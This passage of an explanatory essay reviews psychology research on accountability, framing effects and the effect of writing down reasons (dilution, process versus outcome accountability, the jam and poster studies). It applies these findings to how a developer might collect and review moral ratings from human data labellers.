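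In the same figures, the irrelevant facts shrank the predicted difference between good and poor students, especially when participants were accountable. Accountable participants who knew only the study hours predicted that the hard-working Robert and the idle one would end up 1.24 grade points apart. Those who also read about the tennis and the dating predicted a gap of 0.22. Among participants who weren't accountable, the gap was 1.15 without the irrelevant facts and 0.63 with them.

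### Caution does not explain the result

Accountable students were willing to make extreme predictions when all the facts pointed the same way. Those who had only the relevant facts made predictions at least as bold as everyone else's. Those with additional supporting facts were bolder than their unaccountable counterparts, with 0.78 against 0.67 for Robert and 3.65 against 2.65 for David. This counts against the explanation that accountable people simply avoid bold predictions because they are hard to defend, since they would then have stayed closer to the average whatever they read.

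Accountable students reacted almost equally to an irrelevant fact about Robert, his tennis, and a contradictory one, his boredom with his courses. Their predictions ended up 0.11 and 0.075 points from the average, respectively. This counts against a more favorable possibility that Tetlock and Boettger considered, that accountability makes people more selective about evidence, because selective students would have reacted less to the tennis and more to the boredom. In David's case, the unaccountable students were the ones who clearly distinguished the two kinds of fact. Their predictions were 1.45 points from the average after irrelevant facts, but only 0.15 points away after contradictory ones.

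The students' notes show that some treated irrelevant facts about Robert as evidence of how he would do academically. One student took his short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would harm his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sports must have plenty of energy and so would do well. When the information about Robert included irrelevant facts, accountable students' notes scored 2.10 for integrative complexity, against 1.50 for other students. When students had only his study hours to consider, accountability made no difference to complexity (1.35 and 1.40).

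Students whose notes were more complex also made more moderate predictions when they had irrelevant facts. But complexity did not explain the whole effect. Among students with irrelevant facts about Robert, the correlation between accountability and bold predictions weakened from −0.36 to −0.21 when the researchers controlled for complexity.

This is a problem for a developer who judges raters by their written reasons. A rater who finds meaning in a student's two-month relationship looks more thoughtful than one who writes "he studies 31 hours a week, so his grades are probably good". A reviewer who rewards long rationales that cover many considerations could therefore reward the worse judgments.

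### Is dilution really a mistake?

Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to their own interpretation. In ordinary conversation, people assume that what they are told is relevant, which the philosopher Paul Grice made one of his principles of conversation. If an experimenter mentions that Robert plays tennis, a sensible listener will suppose that the tennis has something to do with the question. Accountable students had a further reason to think so, because they expected an interview about the information they had used, and few people would want to admit that they had ignored most of it.

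The students had explicit permission to treat the information as useless, and other students easily saw that these facts were worthless for predicting grades. Dilution also occurs in experiments with marbles or balls drawn from containers, where the right answer can be calculated. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that researchers could separate bias from conversational habit by varying how conversational the presentation of the facts seemed. They also expected dilution to disappear if the facts were too remote for anyone to work into a story about Robert, such as methane storms on Jupiter.

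The objection affects how much we should blame the students more than it affects what we should expect from raters. Raters also assume that whoever wrote an item included the details for a reason. That inference may be reasonable and still produce labels that depend on irrelevant details, such as tennis.

### Choices that are easy to defend

Accountability can also make people persist with a failing plan. In a 1992 experiment, Simonson and Staw asked participants to choose which of a brewer's products should get extra marketing money, told them that their choice had done badly, and then asked them to divide a further sum. Someone who puts more money into the failing product can keep claiming that the first decision was right. Tetlock and Mellers cite the experiment as evidence that accountability can increase commitment to sunk costs, which are money or effort that can't be recovered. The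 risk is greatest when people feel they must answer for outcomes.

A rater's past scores could influence her later ones, much as money already invested can influence later investments. Suppose a rater has given ten stories of well-meant deceit a 2 and defended each score in writing. An eleventh story makes her wonder whether she has been too lenient. If she gives it a 5, a reviewer may ask about the other ten, so another 2 is the easier choice. Her labels would then be consistent because she wanted to avoid questions about her earlier scores. No study of raters appears to have tested this, and a rater who can correct old scores without a penalty would have much less reason to do it.

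In 1989, Simonson studied consumer choices by people who had no past decision to protect. He found that two effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. The first is the attraction effect. Suppose a shopper can't decide between a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, better one. If the shop adds a third camera that costs as much as the expensive one but is slightly worse, the better camera becomes more popular, because "it beats that one at the same price" is a convenient reason to choose it. The second is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it falls between two extremes.

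The attraction effect could matter when raters rank several chatbot answers. If two answers are about equally good and a third is a clumsier version of the first, raters who must explain their ranking may favour the first because they can point out that it is clearly better than the third. The compromise effect suggests that accountable raters might be drawn to a 4 for the pharmacist, since they could defend it both to a reader who cares about the patient and to one who cares about the records. The students' bold predictions about Robert are consistent with this. All their facts supported the same conclusion, so a bold prediction was the easiest to defend, whereas there are good reasons on both sides of the pharmacist's case.

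Accountability has other unwelcome effects. Tetlock and Mellers list studies in which it made people more susceptible to plausible but faulty reasoning and more inclined to avoid risks and uncertain odds. Hall and colleagues mention a 1989 study that linked accountability to more age stereotyping of job applicants. This suggests that asking raters for reasons may not by itself remove prejudice from labels, because a stereotype may be easy to justify if it seems like common sense to both the rater and the reader.

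### When more thought helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asking when accountability reduces biases, has no effect or makes them worse. Their conditions for self-critical thought include knowing in advance that one will be accountable, not knowing the audience's views, and believing that the audience wants accuracy, cares more about how people reach a judgment than about a particular answer, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

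A labelling project can meet most of these conditions by telling raters early that they will have to justify their ratings and by choosing its reviewers well. The condition that reviewers want accuracy is harder to meet for moral questions. A reviewer can insist that raters get the facts of the pharmacist's case right, but telling them to be accurate gives them little guidance on whether to choose a 3 or a 5.

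Even when all the conditions hold, people may think hard and still judge badly. According to Lerner and Tetlock, self-critical thought reduces a bias if it comes from inattention and people can correct it without special training. It doesn't help people who lack the necessary knowledge. For example, expecting an interview won't teach someone how to combine two probabilities. Self-critical thought makes a bias worse if the error is using information that should be ignored but isn't obviously irrelevant, or if the biased answer is the easiest to justify.

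This explains why accountability removed the primacy effect but increased dilution. The mock jurors had neglected relevant evidence, and they used it once they paid more attention. The students who read about Robert's tennis already had too much material, so paying more attention led them to give extra weight to the useless part. Tetlock and Boettger predicted the increase in dilution before they ran their experiment, which makes the explanation more convincing than if researchers had thought of it only after seeing the results. The explanation is still hard to use in practice, because a developer has to know which error raters are making before deciding whether to ask them for reasons.

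Improvements may also disappear when accountability decreases. The Swaddle's *Accountability Alone Isn't Enough to Suppress Workplace Bias* reports research led by Brittany Solomon at Notre Dame. People who had suppressed a bias while highly accountable later wondered what would have happened if they had chosen differently, regretted their decision, and reversed it once they were less accountable. When accountability started low and increased later, people stuck to their biased decision. A project that reviews only its first few batches could get good labels at the start and worse ones afterwards, and adding reviews later might not fix them.

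### How much evidence there is

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* is the broadest survey of these experiments. The reviewers began with 7,022 database records and 344 from earlier reviews, and ended with 211 publications (Aleksovska, 2019, supplement). In their conference summary, *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research*, they describe the effects of accountability on decision-making and behaviour as "primarily desirable".

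That conclusion depends on how the reviewers counted. They scored each test 1 if accountability had a positive effect, −1 if it had a negative one and 0 if it had none, then averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null average 0.67. This method shows how often accountability helped but not how much, and it gives an experiment with 20 people per group the same weight as one with 200. Decision quality was among the better-studied outcomes, with 26 tests.

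The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. Tetlock and Boettger noted in 1989 that all the earlier experiments on reducing bias had used tasks in which more complex thinking was likely to help. If most researchers choose such tasks, most results will be favourable, even if people outside the laboratory often face tasks in which it is unlikely to help. A developer therefore can't use "primarily desirable" to estimate how likely a justification requirement is to improve a particular set of labels.

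A meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from many studies, would answer some of these questions. Harari and Rudolph published one on performance ratings in 2017, and *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites it as evidence that accountability can improve accuracy. No meta-analysis appears to cover the experiments on individual biases, so it is unclear whether an 82% loss is typical of accountable people or unusually large. Judging by the titles in Aleksovska's list, only a few of the experiments concern right and wrong, and none concerns labelling data.

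### Stray details in the pharmacist's story

Nobody in these experiments rated how wrong an act was, so applying the results to the pharmacist is an inference. Suppose that raters who read only the essential facts of the version in which she hides the medicine to sell it give her an average of 6.5, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Other raters also learn that she plays tennis, has two brothers and recently hurt her back. If they diluted their scores in the same proportions as the students did with Robert's grades, raters who didn't have to justify themselves would average about 5.4, and those who did would average about 4.4, only slightly above the midpoint.

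The real effect could be much smaller. The students were predicting something they couldn't see, and were told to choose the midpoint if the facts didn't help. A rater already knows what the pharmacist did, and a 4 on a scale of wrongness doesn't mean "no information". She may not be tempted to revise her view of a theft because of an irrelevant detail, such as the thief having brothers.

Accountability may also distort moral ratings, because moral stories give raters many chances to connect one detail with another. If the pharmacist is curt with customers, a rater preparing to defend her score might decide that curtness shows a lack of care, and that someone who doesn't care about people probably had a selfish motive. Unlike the detail about tennis, this one would push the score in one direction instead of pulling it towards the middle.

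Developers can leave details like the tennis out of a short story written for a test, but a real conversation between a user and a chatbot may be full of the user's hobbies, family and mood. Developers could tell raters that some details are there by chance and that a justification can leave them out, which would weaken the conversational reason for using them.

A developer could test whether accountability makes dilution worse by comparing scores for the story with and without the irrelevant details, and requiring only half the raters of each version to justify their scores. If the details change the scores more among accountable raters, then asking for reasons has made those labels worse by the raters' own standards. The test should include both a mild wrong and a serious one, because dilution would pull their scores closer together and averaging them could hide the change.

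## Should people answer for how they judged or for whether they were right?

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to answer for how they thought (process accountability), not for whether they were right (outcome accountability). Most organisations mix the two. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) trace disputes over the right mix in schools, hospitals, sales teams and intelligence agencies. They also observe that partisans tend to want strict outcome accountability for people they distrust, but let people they trust defend themselves by saying they followed good practice.

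### Bad luck and empty ritual

Suppose an intelligence analyst estimates, on good evidence, that a government has a 20% chance of falling this year, and it falls. If her superiors look only at results, she seems to have blundered, and a colleague who guessed wildly that it would fall seems brilliant. A correct warning can also look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the Y2K computer bug, where people still argue about whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked.

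Analysts who fear blame for bad luck may stay close to the consensus, since nobody can fire all of them, or insist that a failed forecast was right except for the timing. They may also manipulate the measure. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, managers shifted the dates of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers of analysts could similarly improve their accuracy scores by taking on more easy questions.

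Process accountability avoids some of this because a superior can check the work before anyone knows how events will turn out. A 2007 directive for American intelligence agencies mostly sets standards of this kind. It requires analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, express uncertainty and consider alternatives where appropriate.

But an analyst can write a paragraph on alternatives because the directive asks for one, without seriously considering them, and reviewers who share her outlook may approve it. Tetlock and Mellers also worry that analysts will spend their effort on looking rigorous instead of understanding the world. And if nobody checks results, an analyst who disagreed with her colleagues and turned out to be right gets no credit.

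### What the laboratory comparisons found

In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Participants' probability judgments were better calibrated, or closer to how often they were right, when they had to answer for how they judged (process accountability) than for whether they were right (outcome accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which tells him what to achieve but not how.

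Later researchers often cite this result as evidence that process accountability improves judgment, but the improvement was limited. Process accountability improved calibration in one experiment, and in another it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that are true than to things that are false, but it did not make people more accurate overall. People held accountable for their process also used irrelevant information more often, as Tetlock and Boettger's students did with Robert's tennis.

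*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments on which tasks benefit from process accountability. Participants predicted a number from several visible features, called cues. In one version, they used the colour, size, shape and keyboard layout of phones for elderly people to predict how popular each phone would be, and learned the right answer after each prediction. Participants accountable for process expected to justify how they judged a phone's popularity, while the others expected to be evaluated only on accuracy.

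People did better under process accountability when each feature added a fixed amount to popularity. De Langhe and colleagues call this an elemental task, which people can solve by working out how much each feature counts and adding up the amounts. In a configural task, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so remembering similar examples works better. Process accountability gave no advantage in that kind of task.

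Moral judgments may often be configural, meaning that how much one fact matters depends on the others. A false entry in the pharmacy's accounts might count heavily against the pharmacist if the patient could have waited a week for a charity to pay, but hardly at all if he would have died that night. If raters judge such cases by comparing them with others they remember, asking how they reached their scores may not improve them.

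### A comparison with people who justified nothing

These experiments mostly compared process accountability with outcome accountability. If the process group does better, that could be because process accountability helped or because outcome accountability did harm. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) therefore compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not.

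In the first experiment, 144 people in Berlin estimated how poisonous cartoon bugs were, from 0 to 50 mg/l, by looking at their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The features combined by multiplication, which made the task configural. Participants judged 25 bugs ten times each, seeing the right answer every time, and then judged 15 new bugs without feedback. On 20 of the 250 training trials, chosen at random, one group had to explain their estimate in writing so that a stranger could reproduce it. Good explanations improved their chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group stated how much poison each feature contributed, and a third did neither.

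The researchers expected written justifications to make judgments worse here by leading people to invent rules for a task they could solve better from memory. In the second experiment, with 110 people in Basel, the right answer could be found by adding up the features, so they expected justifications to help.

Neither prediction came true. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In Berlin, the data on the new bugs were about 5.6 times as likely if all three groups were equally accurate as if they differed. In Basel, the data were about 11 times as likely if justification made no difference as if it made people more accurate. The researchers also fitted mathematical models to each person's estimates to see whether they were adding up features or comparing bugs with remembered ones. Justification did not change how many people used each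 strategy in either experiment.

Having to write a justification made people slightly less confident immediately afterwards. But the quality of their justifications had little relation to their accuracy, with a correlation close to zero in Berlin (−0.03) and weak in Basel (−0.16).

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have favoured process accountability because outcome accountability made people's judgments worse. An important limit of their own experiments is that everyone earned money for accurate estimates and saw the right answers during training, so even those who justified nothing were partly accountable for outcomes. Participants also justified fewer than one estimate in ten, to a stranger they would never meet. This held them less accountable than an interview would, although it resembles what many raters experience.

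### Smaller effects and unfair comparisons

*Hour of Judgment* (Sluga, 2021) reports several experiments comparing the two kinds of accountability. In one, Sluga repeated the phone task with the original instructions and participants from the same university's pool. Process accountability again seemed to make predictions more accurate, but the effect was about half as large as in the original and the evidence for it was much weaker. Unlike in 1996, the two groups' confidence was about equally well calibrated. Sluga also notes that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce Simonson and Staw's finding about the brewer's failing product, another early result in favour of process accountability.

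Some newer results favour holding people accountable for how they judged. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study in which people made better funding decisions when they answered for their process. Sluga adds that they also put more effort into searching the information.

The comparisons may still have been unfair to outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most process groups expected an interview, which may have suggested that the experimenter valued their views. Some outcome groups never expected to talk to anyone and only earned a bonus for good results. Small differences in wording can also make a polite request for reasons sound like a demand.

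The groups also differed in what they knew about the standard they would be judged by. People in process groups usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good way to decide, while people in outcome groups often knew that someone would compare their answers with a statistical model or with the opinions of experts, who in some experiments were fictitious. Since people tend to think more self-critically when they don't know the audience's views, some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may have come from that ignorance. A company with a detailed rulebook would lose this part of the advantage, because its employees could satisfy their superiors by following the rules.

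### Ten months of forecasting

The strongest evidence for outcome accountability comes from forecasting, where judgments can be checked against what happened. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Over ten months, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether a European Union country would report a case of Ebola before June 2015. They gave probabilities, could add written justifications, and could change their forecasts until the answer was known.

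After the same training in good forecasting practice, participants answered at random for outcomes, process or both. People in the outcome group received Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that occurs, and so 25% to its not occurring, scores

$$(1 - 0.75)^2 + (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

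The process group received monthly scores out of 100. Half the score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in justifications. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the justifications were and how well they applied the training. The forecasters couldn't see who had written a justification or what probability it supported. Accuracy and process counted equally for the hybrid group.

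The table shows how accurate each group's averaged forecasts were and how often reading a justification from that group led someone to change a forecast.

| Answering for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings followed by a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

A group that was not held accountable scored 0.41, but Chang and colleagues warn that its members were not well matched with the others. The difference between the outcome and process groups is more trustworthy because people were randomly assigned to them. That difference was smaller when the researchers compared individuals instead of group averages, and on one of their two measures they found no reliable overall difference between individuals.

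Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions that opened early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected this. People who answer for results can try a method and drop it if it doesn't work, while people who answer for following good practice have less reason to look for something better. An hour-long laboratory session would probably miss this advantage.

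Within each group, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate of the three. Good forecasters may include links because they have looked things up, while someone who adds them to raise a score may learn little from them. The process group did not know exactly which behaviours counted, so deliberate gaming is probably not the whole explanation.

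Process accountability helped in a different way, by making the justifications more persuasive to readers. When readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the justification. If that 85% applied equally to all groups, a thousand readings of process-group justifications would produce about 90 better forecasts, compared with 70 for the outcome group, because more readers would change their forecasts.

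The hybrid group came close to the best group on both measures, so an employer may not have to choose between the two kinds of accountability. But the study tested only one version of each kind, and other process guidelines might have worked better.

### A gold label is someone's opinion

Forecasters could learn from their mistakes because Ebola either reached a country by the deadline or didn't. No later event will show whether a rater judged the pharmacist's case correctly, so a developer who wants to hold raters accountable for being right has to mix in stories that already have gold labels from a panel of experts.

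Judging raters against experts' gold labels looks like outcome accountability, because the rater is scored for accuracy and nobody asks how she reached her answer. Her score also depends partly on which experts the developer happened to invite. If three experts rate the pharmacist 3, 5 and 5, the majority makes the gold label a 5, and her own 3 counts as a mistake. Three equally qualified experts might have said 3, 3 and 5, which would have made her 3 correct.

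The scoring also rewards something different. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. Her expected Brier score is

$$2\left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right]$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. She does best by reporting exactly what she believes about the event.

Now suppose a rater thinks the pharmacist deserves a 2, but expects the panel's answer to be 5 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. If the developer penalises her by the squared distance from the gold label, she can expect these penalties for reporting a 2 and a 4:

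$$0.7(5-2)^2 + 0.3(3-2)^2 = 6.6$$

$$0.7(5-4)^2 + 0.3(3-4)^2 = 1.0$$

Her best answer is therefore a 4, though she neither believes it nor expects the panel to give it. Her own view of the pharmacist matters only if she treats it as a clue to what the panel thinks.

On a factual question, a rater trying to guess the panel's answer will usually give the same answer as one trying to guess the truth. A rater who disagrees with the gold label on whether the pharmacist recorded the missing medicine can point to a sentence in the story, and the developer can correct the label. But a rater who disagrees about how wrong the pharmacist was can only offer reasons, and under this kind of scoring nobody has an occasion to read them.

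Feedback makes the difference larger over time. A forecaster who sees her results learns about the world, but a rater who sees the gold labels for twenty stories about well-meant deceit learns how severe the panel is. The rater will probably agree with the panel more often on new stories, and the developer may record this as improved accuracy, even though her agreement would also have risen if the panel had been harsher. She is now accountable to an audience whose views she knows, and she may simply adopt those views.

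The laboratory studies that scored people against experts' opinions are therefore closer to gold-label scoring than the forecasting tournament is. *The social context of accountability* is also closer, since some raters of an interviewer expected a reward for matching "true" performance scores. Half of the participants knew that the supervisor had given a low rating, which would be an obvious clue for anyone trying to guess those scores.

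### What a reviewer could check instead

A reviewer applying a process standard to the pharmacist's case would have to accept either a 2 or a 6 if the rater reached it well. The reviewer can take some of the checks from the directive for intelligence analysts, such as whether the rater has the facts right and whether she has presented a guess as part of the story, for example that the owner would never notice the loss. A rater who gives a 2 should be able to say what is wrong with falsifying accounts, and one who gives a 6 should be able to say what the patient stood to lose. A rater who gave a much higher score to a nurse who altered a chart for similar reasons should be able to name a difference between the cases.

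The reviewer could also check whether the reasons lead to the score. Hoffmann and colleagues asked participants to explain an estimate without stating it, so that someone else could work it out. If a second rater reads "she helped someone, but she also lied" and can't tell whether the score was a 2 or a 6, the first rater has listed considerations without saying how much they count. But a rater could pass this test with bad reasoning, for example by giving every helpful person a 2.

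Reviewers should preferably do as much of their assessment as possible without seeing the rater's score, as the readers in the forecasting tournament did, so that they can't just reward scores that match their own. Hiding the score works less well for moral questions because a rationale usually reveals which side the rater took. A developer could deal with this by giving each rationale to two reviewers who disagree about the case and accepting criticisms that both make.

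A process standard can also contain a moral view that nobody intended. If reviewers praise appeals to rules as "rigorous" and call appeals to the patient's suffering "emotional", raters will learn to write about rules. In Brown's *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff who had to justify themselves fell back on their department's preferred way of deciding, and a panel of lawyers or nurses might likewise expect raters to reason the way its own profession does. Showing raters examples of excellent rationales, as the forecasting researchers did for their process group, adds to the risk because a moral example also shows which conclusion the company finds easy to praise. A developer could reduce that risk by showing equally good rationales for a 2 and a 6.

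Raters can also come to meet the standard by rote. If reviewers count the considerations in each rationale, raters will soon include a sentence beginning "on the other hand" in every one. Reviewers could check for this by changing a fact in the story that should matter, such as by giving the patient a free supply of the same medicine at home. A rater who still writes that the patient's need partly excuses the theft is probably repeating a formula.

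No experiment appears to have compared process standards with gold labels for moral ratings. A developer could try a version of the hybrid arrangement that holds raters accountable for accuracy on factual questions and for their reasoning about how wrong the act was. This would check for careless reading without telling raters which moral score to give. It would also cost more than automatically comparing scores with gold labels, because someone has to read the reasons.

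## Does writing down reasons change a judgment even without an audience?

If writing a rationale were enough to improve a label, a developer wouldn't have to pay anyone to read it. Most accountability experiments can't isolate the effect of writing, because the participants who gave reasons also expected someone to question them. The 1989 experiment provides limited evidence, since participants with no audience gave much the same ratings on average whether they wrote down their thoughts before or after rating. But they wrote whatever came to mind, which is a looser task than giving reasons for a score.

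A cleaner test would have one group write reasons that nobody will read and another group spend the same amount of time on something else. Few experiments both keep the reasons private and match the time spent.

### What writing might do

Writing takes time, and a first reaction may fade while the rater types. If the delay is all that matters, a required pause before scoring would work just as well and take less effort.

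Writing a reason also makes the rater look at the item again. A rater who starts to type "the patient would have died that night" may check the pharmacist's story and find that the patient could have waited a week. As with accountability, this helps only with errors that the rater can recognise on a second look.

Writing down reasons may do harm by giving extra weight to whatever is easy to put into words. "She falsified the accounts" is a complete objection in four words, but it may take a paragraph to explain why the patient's situation matters so much, and few raters will write one for their two-hundredth item. If a rater then bases her score on what she has typed, the falsification counts for more than it did before she wrote.

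Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, give the example of someone who likes a Monet painting. When she asks herself why, the easiest things to say are that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. She may then adopt, at least for a while, the lower opinion that these reasons imply. Wilson and colleagues think this is most likely when people know little about the subject or when their feelings and beliefs about it already conflict.

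### Strawberry jam

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In the first study, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked each one. Expert tasters had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th in a larger set. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university major.

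The students who wrote about their majors agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, but those who analysed their reasons hardly agreed with them, with a correlation of 0.11, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

These students had no audience for their reasons. In the version of the procedure that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe in a teaching video, the experimenter tells them that the questionnaire is only for organising their thoughts, then throws it in the bin. A second experimenter, who doesn't know which group they are in, gives them the rating form, which they put in a covered box. The control group also spends time writing, so a delay before the rating can't easily explain the result, although the control group spends less of that time thinking about jam.

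The MIT Press Reader raises two objections. The first is that students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because they thought somebody might check whether the two were consistent. The experimenter did not keep the reasons, which weakens this objection. The second is that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have relied on whatever they could still remember. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to prove much, but raters are in the same position as those students because the story is still on the screen while they write.

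The experts' opinion may also be the wrong standard, since a student who prefers the 32nd-ranked jam hasn't made a mistake if she enjoys it.

### Posters and regret

The 1993 study used the participants' own later opinion as the standard, instead of the experts'. The researchers showed 43 female students two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote up to half a page about why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Again nobody collected the reasons, and the experimenter put them in the bin.

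On a nine-point scale, the control group liked the art posters about 3.2 points more than the humorous ones. Among students who had written reasons, the difference was about 0.6. The experimenter let each student choose a poster to take home while nobody was watching. In the control group, 20 of 21 chose an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 among those who had written reasons.

About 25 days later, another researcher phoned the students to ask whether they had hung the poster up, whether they planned to keep it and how much they liked it. Students who had written reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than the control group. The two groups had liked their posters equally on the day they chose them, so the disappointment came later. Wilson and colleagues think that the features the students had written about lost their importance over the following weeks, and the students'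 original preferences returned.

A rater might go back to her earlier moral view in the same way. If she gives the pharmacist a 6 after writing about honesty, and a 3 two weeks later when nobody asks for reasons, the first score may have reflected what was easiest to write. A developer might instead think she gave the 6 because she expected a reviewer to read her reasons, since people also drop opinions they have adopted for an audience. To separate the effect of writing from the effect of an audience, some raters would have to write their reasons in a box that deletes the text before anyone reads it.

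In an earlier experiment that Wilson and colleagues describe, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while well-informed people did not. Writing down reasons may therefore be less likely to change the judgment of a rater who has often thought about white lies than that of one who has never considered whether a pharmacist may bend the rules.

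### Choosing courses

In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students considered which psychology courses to take. The "experts" were students who had already taken the courses. According to *Thinking Too Much*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, one group wrote down reasons for and against taking each of nine courses, another rated how each piece of information affected their interest, and a control group only read the information. The control students therefore had less to do and may have spent less time on the task.

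Both kinds of analysis made students' course choices agree less with the experts'. The effect was weaker for students who wrote reasons than for those who rated every piece of information. Students who wrote reasons were less likely than the control group to register for the best courses, but their ratings of the courses did not differ significantly from the control group's. Wilson and Schooler think rating every piece of information made the courses seem more alike, because each had some good and some bad features.

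A detailed scoring form could look thorough and still pull different stories towards the same middling score, as irrelevant details did with the predictions about Robert. For example, a developer might ask raters to score the patient's need, the deceit, the owner's loss and the risk to other customers before giving an overall rating.

### Does the harm appear on other tasks?

The poster study found the same pattern as the jam study, but Wilson and Schooler worked on both, so it is not an independent replication. McMackin and Slovic (2000) tested the idea separately in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* and found that explicit reasoning made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. Both results came from the same study, so they are hard to attribute to differences between laboratories.

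Another paper, *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality*, used multiplication, where rules determine the answer, as its analytical task and assessing faces as its intuitive task. Most people can explain how they multiplied two numbers but would struggle to explain why a face looks kind.

A developer with both kinds of item might collect some labels with reasons and some without. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* argues for averaging intuitive and analytical judgments. In its first study, participants estimated the dates of historical events. One group had seven seconds per question and instructions to follow its intuition, and another had unlimited time and instructions to think carefully about its reasons. Averaging makes sense for dates because one person's guess may be too early and another's too late. If the quick raters give the pharmacist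 a 3 and the careful ones give her a 5, the average of 4 is not necessarily closer to a correct rating.

### When only the wording changes

Researchers can also test judgments without experts by describing the same facts in two ways. If people's choices change with the description, that is a framing effect. In the classic example, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. But when the same programmes are described as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most people choose the gamble.

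This is a useful test for moral labels because the wording shouldn't matter, so nobody has to decide which programme is right.

Three studies reached different conclusions about whether giving reasons helps. In 1991, Miller and Fagley found that the wording of a problem affected choices only when they didn't ask participants for a rationale. In 1997, Sieck and Yates found that justification reduced the effect, but only after participants had spent 50 minutes thinking about the problem. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003), LeBoeuf and Shafir considered this too little evidence for a claim many researchers had begun to accept, and ran a larger test.

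Researchers gave 365 Princeton students several problems from a set of seven, with each student seeing only one wording of each problem. Half of the students had to write the researchers a brief reason for each choice, and the other half just ticked an option. The students who gave reasons knew that a researcher might read what they wrote, but nobody had told them to expect questions. They presumably also took longer, because the other group had nothing to write.

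The wording affected answers to all seven problems. For the disease, 28% gambled when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. Asking for reasons did not significantly reduce the effect in any problem, and in one about cancer treatment it increased the effect. Some students read the survival rates for surgery and radiation, and others read the death rates. The wording had no reliable effect on students who only ticked an option, but it did affect those who explained their choice.

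That one exception may be due to chance. LeBoeuf and Shafir checked 28 ways in which justification, wording and how much a student enjoys hard thinking might interact, and found one significant result. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 1.4 of 28 such checks would look significant even if there were no real interactions.

### Why the framing studies disagree

Miller and Fagley's evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. As LeBoeuf and Shafir point out, several of their problems showed no framing effect even among participants who gave no reasons, so justification had no effect to reduce. Two problems showed the effect when participants gave no rationale. Another showed it only when they gave one, the opposite of what one would expect if giving reasons reduced framing effects.

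The 50-minute wait could explain Sieck and Yates's result, since participants may have thought of other ways to describe the problem or been distracted from the original wording. Even then, among those who gave reasons, the share choosing the certain option still differed by 18 percentage points between wordings. Few labelling projects could spend 50 minutes on each item in any case.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a framing effect. In a 1993 study by Takemura, 54% of participants who justified their choices gambled when the problem described gains, and 81% did when it described losses. Because most people gambled under both wordings, Takemura did not call this a framing effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir do, because the wording changed many people's choices, whether or not it changed the majority choice. Their definition is better for labels, because a rise from 54% to 81% in raters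 who call an act wrong would be a large change in the data even though the majority vote stayed the same.

Thinking hard did help once people could see that they were being inconsistent. In a second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both wordings of two problems, with other tasks in between, and measured how much each student enjoyed difficult thinking. In the disease problem, 79% of those who enjoyed it more chose the same option both times, compared with 65% of the others. Yet the wording had influenced both groups' first answers equally. The students who enjoyed difficult thinking more had apparently noticed that the two versions were similar and stuck to their first answer.

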